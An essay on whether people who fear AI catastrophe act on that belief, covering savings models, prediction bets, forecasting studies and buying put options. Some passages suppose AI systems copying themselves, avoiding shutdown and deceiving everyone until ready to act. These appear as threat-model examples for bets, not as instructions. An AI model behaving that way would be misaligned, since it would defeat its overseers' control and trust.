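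The researchers surveyed 27 people from the Bible study but excluded a mother and daughter who had discussed their answers and two visitors who weren't followers. Of the remaining 23, only one would accept less than $500 in a month in place of $5 today, and that person wanted $200. The 29 Adventists wanted a median of $7 and an average of about $20. An extra $2 for waiting a month is a lot on $5, but it is within the usual range in laboratory studies of patience.

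The Adventists supply what an onlooker to the prepaid bets lacks, an estimate of how much people like these want for waiting when they don't expect the world to end. If $7 in four weeks is worth $5 today, ordinary impatience multiplies the value of later money by 5/7. A follower with credence p in the prophecy who asks for $500 then satisfies

5 = (5/7) × (1 − p) × 500,

which makes p 98.6%. That is a minimum for anyone who would have turned down more than $500, and it is also too low if she was averse to risk. The same sum for the person who wanted $200 gives 96.5%. The followers had nothing to repay, so the researchers had no need to worry about collateral or default. The followers did have to trust the researchers to pay, but the Adventists evidently trusted them.

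Marginal Revolution's *The demand for religious beliefs and the economics of faith* (2016) concluded that such groups "really mean it", at least in an experiment. That seems right, though refusing the money cost participants less than the $500 figure suggests. A participant who circled every sum above $5 would receive $79 on average if her choice counted. Refusing them all cost her about $37 in the group with a 50% chance and less than $5 in the group with a 6% chance. Some people would pay that much to avoid feeling disloyal, even in private. The study's ethics rules ruled out larger sums, so nobody knows whether the followers would have refused $500,000.

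The two probabilities were meant to test whether people give up a belief when holding it costs them more money. Augenblick and colleagues suggest that followers partly chose to believe because they thought belief would save them. If so, a higher cost should lead less committed followers to stop believing. The researchers found no difference between the groups, but with 23 people they could have detected only a large one. About half the people they approached declined to take part after reading the consent form, and some objected that the study resembled gambling. The researchers thought the strictest believers were the most likely to refuse.

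Camping's followers also did what Caplan thinks pessimists should do. News reports described believers emptying their bank accounts and closing their businesses, and several participants told the researchers they were making similar decisions. So people who are almost certain the world will end on a date a few weeks away do handle money differently.

The method would work much worse on people who don't expect the end on a particular date. The Adventists gave Judgment Day a 40% chance, on average, of coming in their lifetimes. If that means the next 40 years, the chance for any four weeks is about 0.1%, which should add less than a cent to the $7. Even a pessimist who put the risk at 15% a year, the rate Colbourn needed to break even on his bet with Caplan, should ask for only about 9 cents more. Measuring her credence would require offering her a choice between money now and money in, say,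 ten years, and differences in wealth and impatience would then matter as much as they do in a prepaid bet. A comparison group would help account for those differences, if anyone could find one that resembled AI pessimists in everything but their pessimism.

The followers did not give up when the prophecy failed, either. Two hours after the Rapture was due to start, the moderator of an online forum about the prophecy posted a 6,600-word essay arguing that it would begin at midnight in Jerusalem instead. When midnight passed, someone pointed out that he had forgotten daylight saving time. Members kept proposing new dates until 23 May, when Camping announced that a "spiritual judgment" had taken place.

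### Saving under the threat of nuclear war

Nuclear war is a closer match for AI, because many people have thought it fairly likely without knowing when it would come. Slemrod (1986), in *Saving and the Fear of Nuclear War*, reasoned that a greater threat makes people expect a shorter future, and so makes them less willing to put off spending. He tested this by adding measures of how threatened people felt to a standard equation for the US saving rate after the Second World War. Russett (1994), in *Did Americans Expectations of Nuclear-War Reduce Their Savings*, ran a similar test for 1948 to 1993, using a new series of opinion polls and a measure of expert opinion from the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. Expecting war had a statistically significant negative effect on saving in much of that period.

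The effect of fear is hard to isolate in one country's history, which contains only a few big swings in fear, while taxes, inflation and pensions were changing at the same time. Comparing individuals avoids some of this problem. *Diminished Expectations of Nuclear War and Increased Personal Savings* (Russett and Slemrod, 1992) uses telephone surveys from April and October 1990. Respondents who thought nuclear war more likely were less likely to be saving rather than running savings down, and they planned to save less. This remained true after controlling for many demographic, economic and psychological characteristics. But the surveys can't show that fear caused the low saving, because someone with little money and a bleak view of her own prospects might report both.

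These studies partly support the sceptics, since they suggest that people who fear a catastrophe save less. It is harder to tell whether they cut their saving by as much as their stated fears would justify. At the end of 1983, 52% of Americans told Gallup that the chance of a world war within ten years was at least 50%, yet Americans kept saving. Some may have expected to survive, in which case savings could be more useful after the war than before it. But psychologists who looked at such surveys in the 1980s found large gaps between what people believed about nuclear war and what they did about it. If the Gallup answers were sincere, people can believe something frightening and carry on more or less as usual.

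People with a fatal illness are another rough comparison. They spend more on medical care and make moderate changes to their giving, investing and other spending, but their finances otherwise change surprisingly little. Nobody concludes from this that they don't believe their doctors. However, they can keep their savings for children who will outlive them, and an AI pessimist doesn't have that reason to save. This makes the comparison weaker.

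No survey seems to have asked people who expect dangerous AI soon how much they save. The closest evidence is in the Boston Fed's *How Concerns about Artificial Intelligence and Affordability Have Affected Workers’ Expectations*, a 2026 brief on workers' fear of losing their jobs to AI. It uses a panel of about 1,300 US household heads, surveyed in December 2024 and again in December 2025. Workers with this fear were about 8 percentage points more likely than others to expect to save a smaller share of their earnings in the coming year, after allowing for income, age and other differences.

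Economists would normally expect people who fear for their jobs to save more, not less. The Boston Fed researchers suspect that the worried workers were already short of money. Among everyone surveyed in 2025, 35% of those who could afford less than the year before expected to save less, compared with 11% of those who could afford the same. So a researcher who found that AI pessimists save little would have to rule out job worries and rising prices before concluding that the cause was their expectation that the world will end.

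She would also have to rule out optimism. Elon Musk has said that saving for retirement will be irrelevant because AI will make everyone rich. Business Insider's *Trust AI enough to bet your retirement?* put this to newsletter readers, and about 6% of the roughly 200 who replied said they would let AI take care of their retirement. The poll is too small and self-selected to reveal much about the public, but it shows that a person can also give up on a pension because they expect AI to provide for them.

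### How much a pessimist should save

The evidence so far concerns what people do. The sceptics also make an assumption about what people should do, but the right choice depends heavily on how likely they think the end is. Suppose a woman of 60 earns $100,000 a year after tax. She will retire at 70 with a pension of $30,000 a year and expects to live to 80. Her savings keep pace with inflation but earn nothing more, and if the world ends, it ends on the day she retires. If she saves s a year until she retires, she can spend $100,000 − s a year until 70 and $30,000 + s a year after that.

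She is sure to enjoy a dollar she spends now, but has only a 1 − p chance of enjoying a dollar she saves. It still makes sense to save some, because an extra dollar is worth more to her when she has less to spend. Economists describe how quickly it loses value with a number called risk aversion, written γ. If γ is 1, halving her spending doubles the value of an extra dollar. If γ is 2, halving her spending multiplies it by four, and if γ is 4, by sixteen. She does best when

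(yearly spending after 70) / (yearly spending before 70) = (1 − p)^(1/γ).

| Chance of the end within ten years | γ = 1 | γ = 2 | γ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | saves $35,000 a year | saves $35,000 | saves $35,000 |
| 10% | saves $31,600 | saves $33,300 | saves $34,100 |
| 50% | saves $13,300 | saves $23,800 | saves $29,400 |
| 95% | borrows $23,800 | borrows $6,200 | saves $11,700 |
| Credence at which she should save half the normal amount | 42% | 67% | 89% |
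| Credence at which she should stop saving | 70% | 91% | 99% |

At a 10% risk, she should save almost as much as if she had never heard of the danger. A September 2026 column in The Irish Times asked, not very seriously, why anyone would pay into a pension given a forecast that AI had a more than 10% chance of killing everyone by 2030. She should still pay in because she will probably be alive and need the money.

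A credence of 50% should make a visible difference unless she is very cautious, but she shouldn't borrow at any of the three values of γ. So Caplan's expectation of heavy borrowing doesn't fit a pessimist like Colbourn, who put the chance of doom at about 60%. At 95%, it fits only if γ is low. With γ at 1, she would borrow $23,800 a year. If the world survived, she would repay the debt out of her pension and live on $6,200 a year through her seventies. Most people wouldn't want to take that risk, and few banks would lend to her on those terms.

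Ordinary saving becomes hard to defend somewhere between 40% and 90%, depending mostly on how cautious the saver is about money. At 95% it is indefensible at every level of caution in the table, since even the most cautious version of the woman should save only a third of the usual amount. At the professor's 99%, she would save about $1,200 a year. Bloom was right to be suspicious if the professor was saving a normal amount for retirement, though the professor may have said "99%" for effect and meant "very likely".

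These figures depend heavily on other circumstances. With a pension of $60,000, she should stop saving at 40% if γ is 1 and at 87% if γ is 4. With no pension, she should save at least a little unless she is certain of the end. A woman of 30 has more reason to put off saving than a woman of 60. If the world is still here in ten years, she will have another thirty to catch up, although she will have lost ten years of returns.

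*Do negative potential effects of AI imply shorting the market?* (2025), reposted from the weblog Model Thinking, reaches a similar result for someone who lives off investments. The more averse she is to risk, the less the chance of doom should change her spending. In the standard formula for such models, the extra share of her wealth she should spend each year is the hazard rate divided by γ, her coefficient of risk aversion. A 50% chance of doom over ten years is a hazard rate of about 7%, so she should spend an extra 7% a year if γ is 1, and less than 2% if γ is 4.

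### Planning on survival

Pessimists sometimes reply that someone who gives the world a 5% chance of surviving should plan for that 5%, because plans make no difference in the other 95%. This is a good argument for any plan that would lose her nothing if the world ends. It is weaker for saving, because she gives up the enjoyment of spending the money whether or not the world ends, and her savings are useful only if it survives. This is why the amounts in the table fall as p rises. An employer who matches her pension contributions dollar for dollar makes up for a 50% chance that she will never collect.

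Uncertainty about the date gives a pessimist a better reason to hold on to some money. If she spreads her savings over the years to 2030 and the world ends in 2032, she will be broke for her last two years even though she was right about the catastrophe. Religious groups have often revised their predicted dates, which would have left any believer who spent everything by the first date poor when the later ones came. Camping had suggested 6 September 1994 as a possible date in an earlier book. William Miller's movement expected Judgment Day in 1843. When that year passed, a large faction of his followers settled on March 1844, and some of their successors later moved to 1874, 1878 and 1881.

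Odd financial behaviour also damages credibility. Ministers are less likely to take a campaigner's warnings about AI seriously if she empties her pension to travel the world. Sceptics call her a crank if she stops saving, though they also call her insincere if she continues. Concern for credibility may explain why prominent pessimists avoid conspicuous borrowing, but not why they make ordinary pension contributions, which nobody sees and which they could stop without embarrassment.

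Habit probably explains more than any of these reasons. People grow up with a standard plan of studying, working, buying a house and saving for retirement, and there is no comparable plan for those who think the world has ten years left. If nine out of ten sincere pessimists would follow the standard plan anyway, a sceptic learns very little about whether a pessimist is sincere from seeing her pay into a pension. He might learn more from what she has given up to prevent the catastrophe, since a pessimist who thinks it can be stopped has reason to spend borrowed money on stopping it rather than on enjoying herself. Colbourn, for example, had Grilo's money sent to a campaign.

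## Betting on events that would come before the end

A pessimist who expects AI to destroy humanity usually expects other things to happen first. AI systems might evade their owners' attempts to shut them down, or a germ designed with AI might cause a small outbreak before a large one. She can bet on events like these in the ordinary way, because the winner will still be alive to spend the money. Neither side lends the other anything, so onlookers needn't wonder whether she only wanted a cheap loan.

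Such an event is a signpost if it is more likely on the path she fears than on other paths. One commenter discussing a proposal by Simon Lermen, who writes about AI risk, offered to bet on "extinction proxies", such as whether a rogue AI would be operating independently by 2030 and whether AI would be governing cults by 2035.

The best version of the idea is to bet on several warning signs at once. AI could destroy humanity in more than one way, and a pessimist may be fairly sure that it will without knowing which. If she bets only on the signs of one scenario and a different one happens, she loses her money despite being right about the outcome. So she spreads her stake across the signs of every scenario she takes seriously.

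### Setting up the bets

She starts by listing the trajectories, including the events that would come before the end of each. For each trajectory, she picks a signpost that a stranger could check. She then estimates how likely the signpost is if the world is on that trajectory and how likely it is otherwise, and divides the first probability by the second to get the likelihood ratio. The figures in this table are invented.

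| Trajectory | Signpost by the end of 2030 | Chance on this trajectory | Chance otherwise | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI escapes human control | Independent testers find that a leading AI system can copy itself, obtain resources and avoid shutdown | 60% | 20% | 3 |
| AI helps someone start a pandemic | Health authorities trace an outbreak to an AI-designed germ | 20% | 2% | 10 |
| Rivalry over AI leads to world war | Two major powers declare war on each other | 30% | 6% | 5 |
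| Any of these | The US economy grows by 4% a year | 25% | 25% | 1 |

She should drop the last signpost, however much people talk about it, because it is equally likely either way.

Next, she and the optimist need odds. Call the two chances in the table a and b. If her credence in a trajectory is c, she should expect the signpost with probability

c · a + (1 − c) · b.

Suppose she gives the loss of human control a 50% chance and the optimist gives it 1%. She then puts the chance of the testers' finding at 40%, and he puts it at 20.4%. Both expect to profit from a bet at any odds between those figures. If she stakes $30 against his $70 on the finding, each expects to gain about $10.

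They disagree by 49 points about the trajectory but by less than 20 points about the signpost. The second gap is always smaller because it equals the first multiplied by a − b. For the outbreak, the same 49 points would shrink to about 9, even though the outbreak has a higher likelihood ratio.

A signpost bet has to settle late enough for the signpost to appear and early enough for the winner to spend the money. If a bettor expects the end in 2032, a bet that settles in 2030 leaves her two years. If she thinks share prices would fall before the catastrophe, she can make a signpost bet by buying put options, without having to find an optimist to bet against.

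### How far a signpost should move a credence

Someone who sees a signpost should multiply the odds she gives the catastrophe by the signpost's likelihood ratio. A credence of 10% is odds of 1 to 9. A signpost with a ratio of 2 makes the odds 2 to 9, or about 18%. Three independent signposts, each with a ratio of 2, make them 8 to 9, or about 47%. A signpost with a ratio of 1 leaves her credence at 10%, even if it looks alarming.

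She should also update her estimate when a signpost fails to appear. Suppose the signpost had a 60% chance of appearing if the catastrophe is coming and a 30% chance if it isn't. If the date passes without it, her estimate should fall from 10% to about 6%. If the chances were 6% and 3%, the ratio would still be 2, but the signpost's absence should lower her estimate only to 9.7%. Rare signposts usually don't appear, so most of the time people learn little from betting on them.

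The 47% figure assumes that the three signposts are independent. If they always appear together, seeing all three is no more informative than seeing one, and she should stop at 18%. Real signposts for the same trajectory will mostly fall between these two cases, since a single jump in AI's abilities could set off several of them.

### Dividing the stake

The pessimist still has to decide how much to bet on each signpost. The answer is simple if only one bet can pay. She can arrange this by betting on which signpost comes first, with "none by the end of 2030" as one of the outcomes. Suppose a share that pays $1 if outcome i happens costs q(i). If she spends a fraction f(i) of her stake on these shares and outcome i happens, her stake is multiplied by f(i) / q(i).

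Suppose too that she dislikes halving her stake as much as she likes doubling it, which means that she values it by its logarithm. With credence p(i) in each outcome, she wants to make the sum of

p(i) · log [f(i) / q(i)]

as large as possible. An extra dollar on outcome i then benefits her in proportion to p(i) / f(i). If that quantity is higher for one outcome than for another, she should move money towards it, so at the best division it is the same for all of them. Since her credences add up to 1 and so do her fractions, f(i) must equal p(i). She should divide her stake in proportion to her credences, whatever the prices are.

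| Which comes first | Her credence | Price of a $1 share | Her bet out of $1,000 | What she receives if it happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testers' finding | 30% | 15 cents | $300 | $2,000 |
| AI-designed outbreak | 10% | 2 cents | $100 | $5,000 |
| War | 10% | 5 cents | $100 | $2,000 |
| None by the end of 2030 | 50% | 78 cents | $500 | $641 |

By her own probability estimates, she expects to receive about $1,620. Staking everything on the outbreak would raise that to $5,000, but she would have a 90% chance of losing it all.

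An onlooker can read her credences directly from the fourth column, whereas from a prepaid bet he could learn only that her credence was above some threshold. But the value of money distorts this bet too, though less severely. Suppose she thinks she would have little time left after the testers' finding, so a dollar would be worth only half as much to her. She should then weight each credence by the value of money in that outcome, which lowers her bet on the finding from $300 to about $176. The onlooker would put her credence at 18% when it is really 30%.

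He also learns only what she thinks of the signpost. To get back to the trajectory he has to reverse the earlier formula, which gives

c = (her credence in the signpost − b) / (a − b).

If she gives the testers' finding a 40% chance and he assumes that a is 60% and b is 20%, he will conclude that she gives the loss of control a 50% chance. If she actually thinks b is 30%, she gives it a 33% chance. She might also think b is 40%, because she expects AI companies to build such systems whether or not they turn out to be dangerous. In that case, she could be betting heavily on the finding without fearing the loss of control at all.

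### Bets that people have signed

Most of the signed bets are about how fast AI will change things. In 2022 Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu, who study AI trends, offered to bet against people who expected human-level AI soon, using a list of technical milestones. Barnett conceded the following year, well before the deadline.

Yudkowsky and fellow AI researcher Paul Christiano disagreed about how abruptly AI would advance. Christiano gave a less than 8% chance that an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, while Yudkowsky gave more than 16%. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk*, AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. This result was at least twice as likely under Yudkowsky's view of AI progress as under Christiano's, so someone who had given Yudkowsky's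 view a 10% chance of being right and Christiano's 90% should have raised Yudkowsky's to about 18%. But both men were already worried about catastrophe, and the ability to solve olympiad problems falls far short of the ability to cause one.

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell and the funder Open Philanthropy, thinks AI will transform the world economy but is undecided whether the change will be good or bad. Caplan's *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky* sets out a bet that covers both possibilities. Karnofsky wins $5,000 if, in any year up to the end of 2044, the world's output is at least four times its 2024 level or at most half of it. Otherwise Caplan wins $1,000. Quadrupling in twenty years would take growth of about 7% a year. Caplan is the judge, and has agreed to count production that official statistics might miss, such as goods that AI systems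 make in space for their own purposes.

Karnofsky expects to break even if he gives the two outcomes a combined 17% chance. That figure doesn't show how much of the 17% is famine, and someone with no fear of AI could take his side hoping for a boom. No money changes hands if either man dies before the bet settles, so Karnofsky can collect on a catastrophe only if both men survive it, and he gets nothing for predicting extinction.

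*Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) records a much larger wager, which five people agreed on the social network X over two days that August. William MacAskill, Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen staked $60,000 between them that US output per person, after inflation, will grow by at least 15% within a year at some point before the end of 2033. Benjamin Moll and Andrew Ho staked $240,000 that it won't. Growth is measured from the highest level that output per person had reached at least a year earlier, so a rebound from a recession doesn't count. Only humans count as people, even if official statistics come to include AI systems in the population. The bet settles as soon as official figures show such growth. Nobody has put money aside, because the parties are relying on their reputations.

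The odds imply a 20% chance of explosive growth, if money keeps its value. But such growth would make most people richer, so an extra dollar would matter less to them. If v is the value of a dollar after explosive growth, compared with its value otherwise, the person betting on fast growth breaks even if its probability is 1 / (1 + 4v). If v is one half, that probability is 33%. MacAskill partly avoids this problem because his winnings would go to a charity that works on AI safety or similar risks and might find money especially useful at that point.

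### Betting on protection

Lermen suggests that pessimists reverse the usual signpost bet by betting on protective policies, such as a US moratorium on data centres before 2030 or a serious agreement between the United States and China on the most advanced AI. If the policy isn't adopted, the pessimist loses money that she expected to have little time to spend. If it is, she gets paid in a world where she expects to live longer.

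Suppose she thinks a moratorium has a 10% chance, and that without one she has only a 50% chance of living to enjoy her money. With a dollar worth 1 if the moratorium passes and 0.5 if it doesn't, the most she should pay for a $1 share is

0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5),

or about 18 cents. She can therefore trade with anyone who has a view on the moratorium, and doesn't need to find an optimist about AI. If she pays 15 cents to someone who also gives the moratorium a 10% chance, the seller expects a profit of 5 cents. She expects to lose 5 cents, and is still content, because she is moving money to the outcome in which she can use it.

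One reply is that this would distort the market's price. A price of 18 cents might mean that traders give the moratorium an 18% chance, or that they give it 10% and are frightened. The distortion would probably be small while pessimists have little money in the market, since anyone who thought the true chance was 10% could profit by selling to them until the price fell. But then the price would reveal little about the pessimists' fear.

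Other commenters objected that a $100 bet on a moratorium gives whoever takes the other side a $100 incentive to block it, and locks up money that could have gone to the campaign. Another doubted that money is always worth more when good policies pass. Money is worth most to someone who wants to spend her winnings on reducing the danger when the outcome is still uncertain, and much less if the problem is already solved or hopeless. Lermen answered that he meant money for personal spending.

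### What pessimists and optimists expected to learn by 2030

In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe the most thorough search for good signposts so far. They recruited eleven pessimists, mostly AI safety researchers, and eleven optimists, nine of whom were superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. For eight weeks in April and May 2023, the two groups debated online and on video calls, looking for questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The study defined an existential catastrophe as extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years.

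The debate changed the estimates very little. The median pessimist went from 25% to 20% and the median optimist from 0.10% to 0.12%. Six pessimists lowered their estimates, but three of them did so because governments and the public had started to take the danger more seriously. Each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain why they still disagreed.

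The participants and researchers came up with about 250 ideas, and the researchers turned the most promising into forecasting questions. For each question, participants estimated how likely the event was and how likely the catastrophe would be if the event happened. The table gives likelihood ratios calculated from each group's median answers. These ratios are rough because there were few participants and the medians can come from different people. The researchers also inferred the estimates of how likely the catastrophe would be if the event didn't happen.

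| Event by 2030 | Chance given by pessimists | Chance given by optimists | Pessimists' likelihood ratio | Optimists' likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testers find that leading AI can copy itself, obtain resources and evade shutdown | 25% | 1% | 1.1 | 9 |
| AI kills large and growing numbers of people in two separate events | 5% | 0.25% | 0.7 | 13 |
| Two major powers are at war for at least a year | 11.5% | 2% | 2.5 | 1.6 |
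| Three of five named AI safety researchers halve their estimates of the risk | 20% | 3% | 0.17 | 1 |
| The US government requires tests of AI systems before release | 80% | 10% | 1 | 1 |
| US economic growth averages at least 4% a year from 2023 | 25% | 10% | 1 | 1 |

What the testers would find was the best question for bringing the two sides together, and it also makes a good bet. At a price of 10 cents for a $1 share, the median pessimist would expect to gain 15 cents and the median optimist 9 cents. Yet Rosenberg and colleagues calculate that learning the answer would narrow a typical pair's gap of 22.7 points by only 1.2 on average, or about 5%. If the testers did find these abilities, the median pessimist would win her bet at 9 to 1. The two would still be 24 points apart, with her at 25% and the median optimist at 1%, ten times his starting figure.

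Compulsory testing is an even better bet, because the two groups' forecasts for it were 70 points apart. But it is useless as a warning sign, because the median member of each group would not have changed their view of the catastrophe if testing had become compulsory. A pessimist could make a lot of money from such bets, and become known for her foresight, without producing any evidence about the end of the world.

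One reason for the small effect is that 2030 leaves seventy years to go. Another is that a person's credence today should equal the average of the credences she expects to hold later, because otherwise she would already have a reason to change it. An optimist at 0.1% can therefore expect at most a 10% chance of ever reaching 1%. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* adds that people who disagree a lot are unlikely to have a single question that would settle the matter, because if they had one they would already disagree less.

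These figures are for single questions, whereas the signpost proposal uses several. Each participant's own best question was more informative. For the median pessimist it was about 5% as informative as being told for certain whether AI would cause the catastrophe, and for the median optimist nearly 10%. Nobody asked the participants how they would react to several surprises at once, and the Forecasting Research Institute says it doesn't know how closely the questions are correlated. Ten signposts might close half the gap, or hardly more of it than one would. The two groups also cared about different questions, so a set of bets that changed the pessimists' views might not change the optimists'. Each group's top question was whether people who currently agreed with them would change their minds, which is awkward to bet on because those people could decide who wins.

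### Signs that both sides expect

Both groups thought it very likely that by 2100 AI would outperform humans at more than 95% of economically important mental work. The median optimist gave this a 90% chance and the median pessimist 88%, so the two groups had nothing to bet about, even though many people would regard such AI as the obvious warning sign of an AI catastrophe.

The optimists and pessimists disagreed about what would follow. The median pessimist expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the median optimist by 2450. Optimists also argued that killing everyone is hard, even for an AI with that goal, a claim that no event in 2030 could test directly.

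A signpost may therefore confirm the path without confirming its last step. Suppose a pessimist gives a path a 50% chance, and a 20% chance that it ends in extinction if the world is on it. Her credence in extinction by this route is 10%. A signpost with a ratio of 2 for the path raises the path to 67% and extinction to about 13%. Three independent signposts of that strength raise extinction to about 18%, where the simple calculation gave 47%. Even if every signpost on the path appears, her credence in extinction by this route can't exceed 20%. An optimist who gives the path the same 50%, but the last step only 0.1%, starts at 0.05% and can't exceed 0.1%. They disagree almost entirely about the last step, which bets on the path don't test.

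The study included a question similar to the August 2026 growth bet, about whether growth would exceed 15% in a single year before 2070. The median optimist would put the probability of the catastrophe at 0.5% if it did and 0.1% if it didn't, and the median pessimist would put it at 26% and about 20%. One pessimist, however, would take some comfort from such a year, because it would mean that very capable AI existed and hadn't killed everyone yet.

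In the second row of the table, if AI killed large and growing numbers of people, the median optimist's estimate would rise thirteenfold, but the median pessimist's would fall to 17%. That fall may be due to chance, since only eleven people were asked and the pessimists' median rose to 37% on a quicker version of the question. But the essay *Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities* describes how the same event could move perfectly rational people further apart. In its example, a new AI model finds a great many unknown security flaws in software. One observer thinks the danger has grown because AI's abilities are outrunning human control. Another thinks it has shrunk because he expects the scare to push governments into regulating AI in time.

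### Whether good short-term forecasters are right about the end

A pessimist might hope that winning a series of bets on earlier events would persuade people to trust her prediction about the end itself. The Forecasting Research Institute has some evidence on this from its 2022 tournament, which asked 169 superforecasters and experts about both the near future and the risk of extinction. By 2025, it could check 38 of the short-term questions.

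The experts forecast AI progress better than the superforecasters did. The institute looked at four results: three test scores and the olympiad gold. Experts had given these results an average probability of 24.6%, and superforecasters 9.7%. For the olympiad gold, experts had said 8.6% and superforecasters 2.3%, a ratio of 3.7 in the experts' favour. Multiplying the four ratios gives about 65, which would be overwhelming evidence for the experts if the results were independent. But all four depended on AI improving faster than people expected, so the evidence is much weaker.

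AI experts in the tournament had also given extinction from AI a median chance of 3%, against 0.38% for superforecasters. The experts had predicted AI's progress more accurately, which could support their greater concern, but they did worse on other subjects and had no advantage when the institute counted every subject. For example, they expected green hydrogen to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, while superforecasters expected $4.50 and the actual cost was $7.50. Among individuals, the correlation between short-term accuracy and views on long-term risk was close to zero.

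The test is crude for this purpose. Many of the 38 questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or things that change slowly, and simply predicting that nothing would change was more accurate than the typical forecaster's predictions. Someone could do well without understanding AI. The missing correlation therefore doesn't prove that foresight about AI is useless for judging the danger, though it does mean nobody can yet say that accurate forecasters as a group are more worried than other people, or less.

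### Surviving years and missing predictions

*Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities* argues that another year of human survival is almost no evidence against the view that AI will kill everyone. A theory on which AI kills everyone and a theory on which it doesn't both predict that people will still be here until the catastrophe would happen, so the likelihood ratio of a quiet year is about 1. The essay contrasts this with asteroids, where astronomers can measure orbits and come to agree about the chance of a collision without waiting for one.

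The argument works for a pessimist who thinks the danger begins only when AI passes some level it hasn't yet reached, but not for one who thinks the danger is already here. Suppose her theory implies a hazard rate of 15% a year, and the rival theory implies almost none. Surviving one year is then about 0.85 times as likely under her theory as under the rival, and surviving five years is about 0.44 times as likely. Someone who started with equal chances for the two theories should give hers about 31% after those five years. The essay's claim that a thousand safe years wouldn't change opinions is too strong for any theory that includes dates, though a pessimist can always revise the dates, as Camping's followers did.

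Some critics object that pessimists don't say what unusual events would come before the end. If a pessimist is 99% sure of doom because she understands how intelligence works, they say, she should be able to predict something unusual that would happen first, just as someone who warns of an approaching asteroid should be able to say where in the sky to look for it. They argue that a theory that predicts nothing unusual until everybody dies resembles many prophecies that turned out to be false.

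Pessimists can point out in reply that many of them predicted powerful, general AI when most people thought it was centuries away, and that events so far have favored their view over that one. Neither they nor people who expected the same AI but think it will turn out well can point to a similar success against the other. A likelihood ratio compares two theories, and it is 1 if both predict the same events up to the end.

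The complaint still counts against great confidence. Someone who says that nothing observable before the end would distinguish her theory from an optimist's also admits that nothing observed so far has distinguished them. If she puts the probability of the end at 99% and the optimist puts it at 1%, both numbers must come entirely from the arguments they started with.

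## Buying protection against a crash, and whether there would be a warning

A pessimist can bet on a fall in share prices by buying a put option from an ordinary broker, without having to agree on a definition with anyone or trust anyone's reputation. The economist Tyler Cowen, who co-writes the blog Marginal Revolution, asks why people who fear AI so rarely do this.

### Cowen's challenge

Cowen asks pessimists whether they are short the market, meaning whether they hold positions that gain when shares fall. Many answer that nobody can short the apocalypse. He once listed ten such replies that he considers "first-order wrong". Some people said they didn't want to gamble or didn't know how to short shares. Others said they had already made money from the chip maker Nvidia, or asked whether the stock market had predicted Hitler. Three replies are harder to dismiss: the end might come too suddenly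 for anyone to cash in, nobody knows the date, and money would be useless anyway. Cowen left readers to work out the mistakes themselves, with help from an AI model if needed.

He partly answered this himself in October 2024, in Marginal Revolution's *A funny feature of the AI doomster argument*. He argued that things would get visibly worse before the end, so a pessimist could profit from the decline and send the money to Somalia to relieve suffering in the years that remained. Many pessimists at a conference in Berkeley had told him there would be no visible decline, because a powerful AI would deceive everyone until it was ready.

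Cowen replied that this amounts to a prediction about persuasion. If share prices won't fall even partly before the end, then neither events nor further thought about the arguments will convince even a few more investors by then. He asked what the pessimists could know that would be "so resistant to spread and persuasion" for the next twenty years, and took the lack of a good answer as a sign that the argument is weak.

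By August 2026 Cowen had turned the challenge into financial advice. In Marginal Revolution's *Mistakes in financial economics*, he told pessimists to spend $5,000 or $10,000 a year on puts that pay only in a severe crash and keep the rest of their money in shares. If the crash never comes, they can think of the premiums as insurance they didn't need. He added that positions that pay when prices fall reveal much more about a person's beliefs than owning shares does, since shares usually earn a normal return even for someone who is completely wrong about AI. Few pessimists buy the puts, and he suspects that deep down they think AI "really won't be that bad after all."

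Whether he is entitled to that conclusion depends on whether a sincere pessimist would gain from the puts.

### What the puts would pay

In this invented example, a share index stands at 1,000. A one-year put with a strike price of 700 gives its owner the right to sell the index at 700 when the year is up. If the index is at 500 by then, she can sell something worth $500 for $700, so the put pays $200. If the index is at 700 or above, the put pays nothing. The put is cheap because the index has to fall a long way before the right is worth using. Traders call such a put "far out of the money".

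Say each put costs $10. For $7,500, the middle of Cowen's range, the pessimist gets 750 puts. If the index falls 50%, the puts pay her $150,000, or 20 times her premium. If it falls 40%, they pay $75,000, and if it falls 30%, they pay nothing.

She thinks there is a one in fifteen chance each year that AI ends the world, which comes to about 50% over ten years. She also thinks there is a 2% chance each year of a 50% crash that has nothing to do with AI, and that possibility alone is worth $3,000 a year to her. The rest depends on two things. One is the chance, s, that a catastrophe would come after a visible 50% crash that happened while her put was still running. The other is u, the value of a dollar in the time she has left after the crash, compared with an ordinary dollar. On average, the puts bring her

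$3,000 + (1/15) · s · u · $150,000 = $3,000 + s · u · $10,000

a year.

| Chance of a visible crash before the end, while the put lasts | Years left to spend the money (u = 1) | Months left (u = 0.5) | Days left (u = 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $13,000 | $8,000 | $3,000 |
| 75% | $10,500 | $6,750 | $3,000 |
| 50% | $8,000 | $5,500 | $3,000 |
| 25% | $5,500 | $4,250 | $3,000 |
| 0% | $3,000 | $3,000 | $3,000 |

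The puts cost $7,500, so she gains only if s times u is above 45%. If she would have years to enjoy the money, the chance of a warning must be above 45%. If she would have only months, it must be above 90%, and if she would have only days, she should never buy.

How much she spends doesn't affect whether the puts are worth buying, because the payoff grows in proportion. The price of each put does matter. If it were $15 instead of $10, the chance of a warning would have to be above 80%, even if she had years to spend the money. But anyone can look up the price, while people's estimates of the chance of a warning range from 0% to 100%.

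Whether people expect a warning can matter more than how likely they think doom is. A woman who gives the catastrophe a 30% chance within ten years, and is sure that markets would crash years before it, expects to gain about $750 a year from the puts. A man who gives it a 90% chance, but sees only a one in ten chance of a warning, expects to lose about $1,400 a year, so he has good reason not to buy them even though he thinks doom is three times as likely. Cowen infers that pessimists who don't buy puts hold their beliefs only mildly, but this works only for pessimists who expect a warning.

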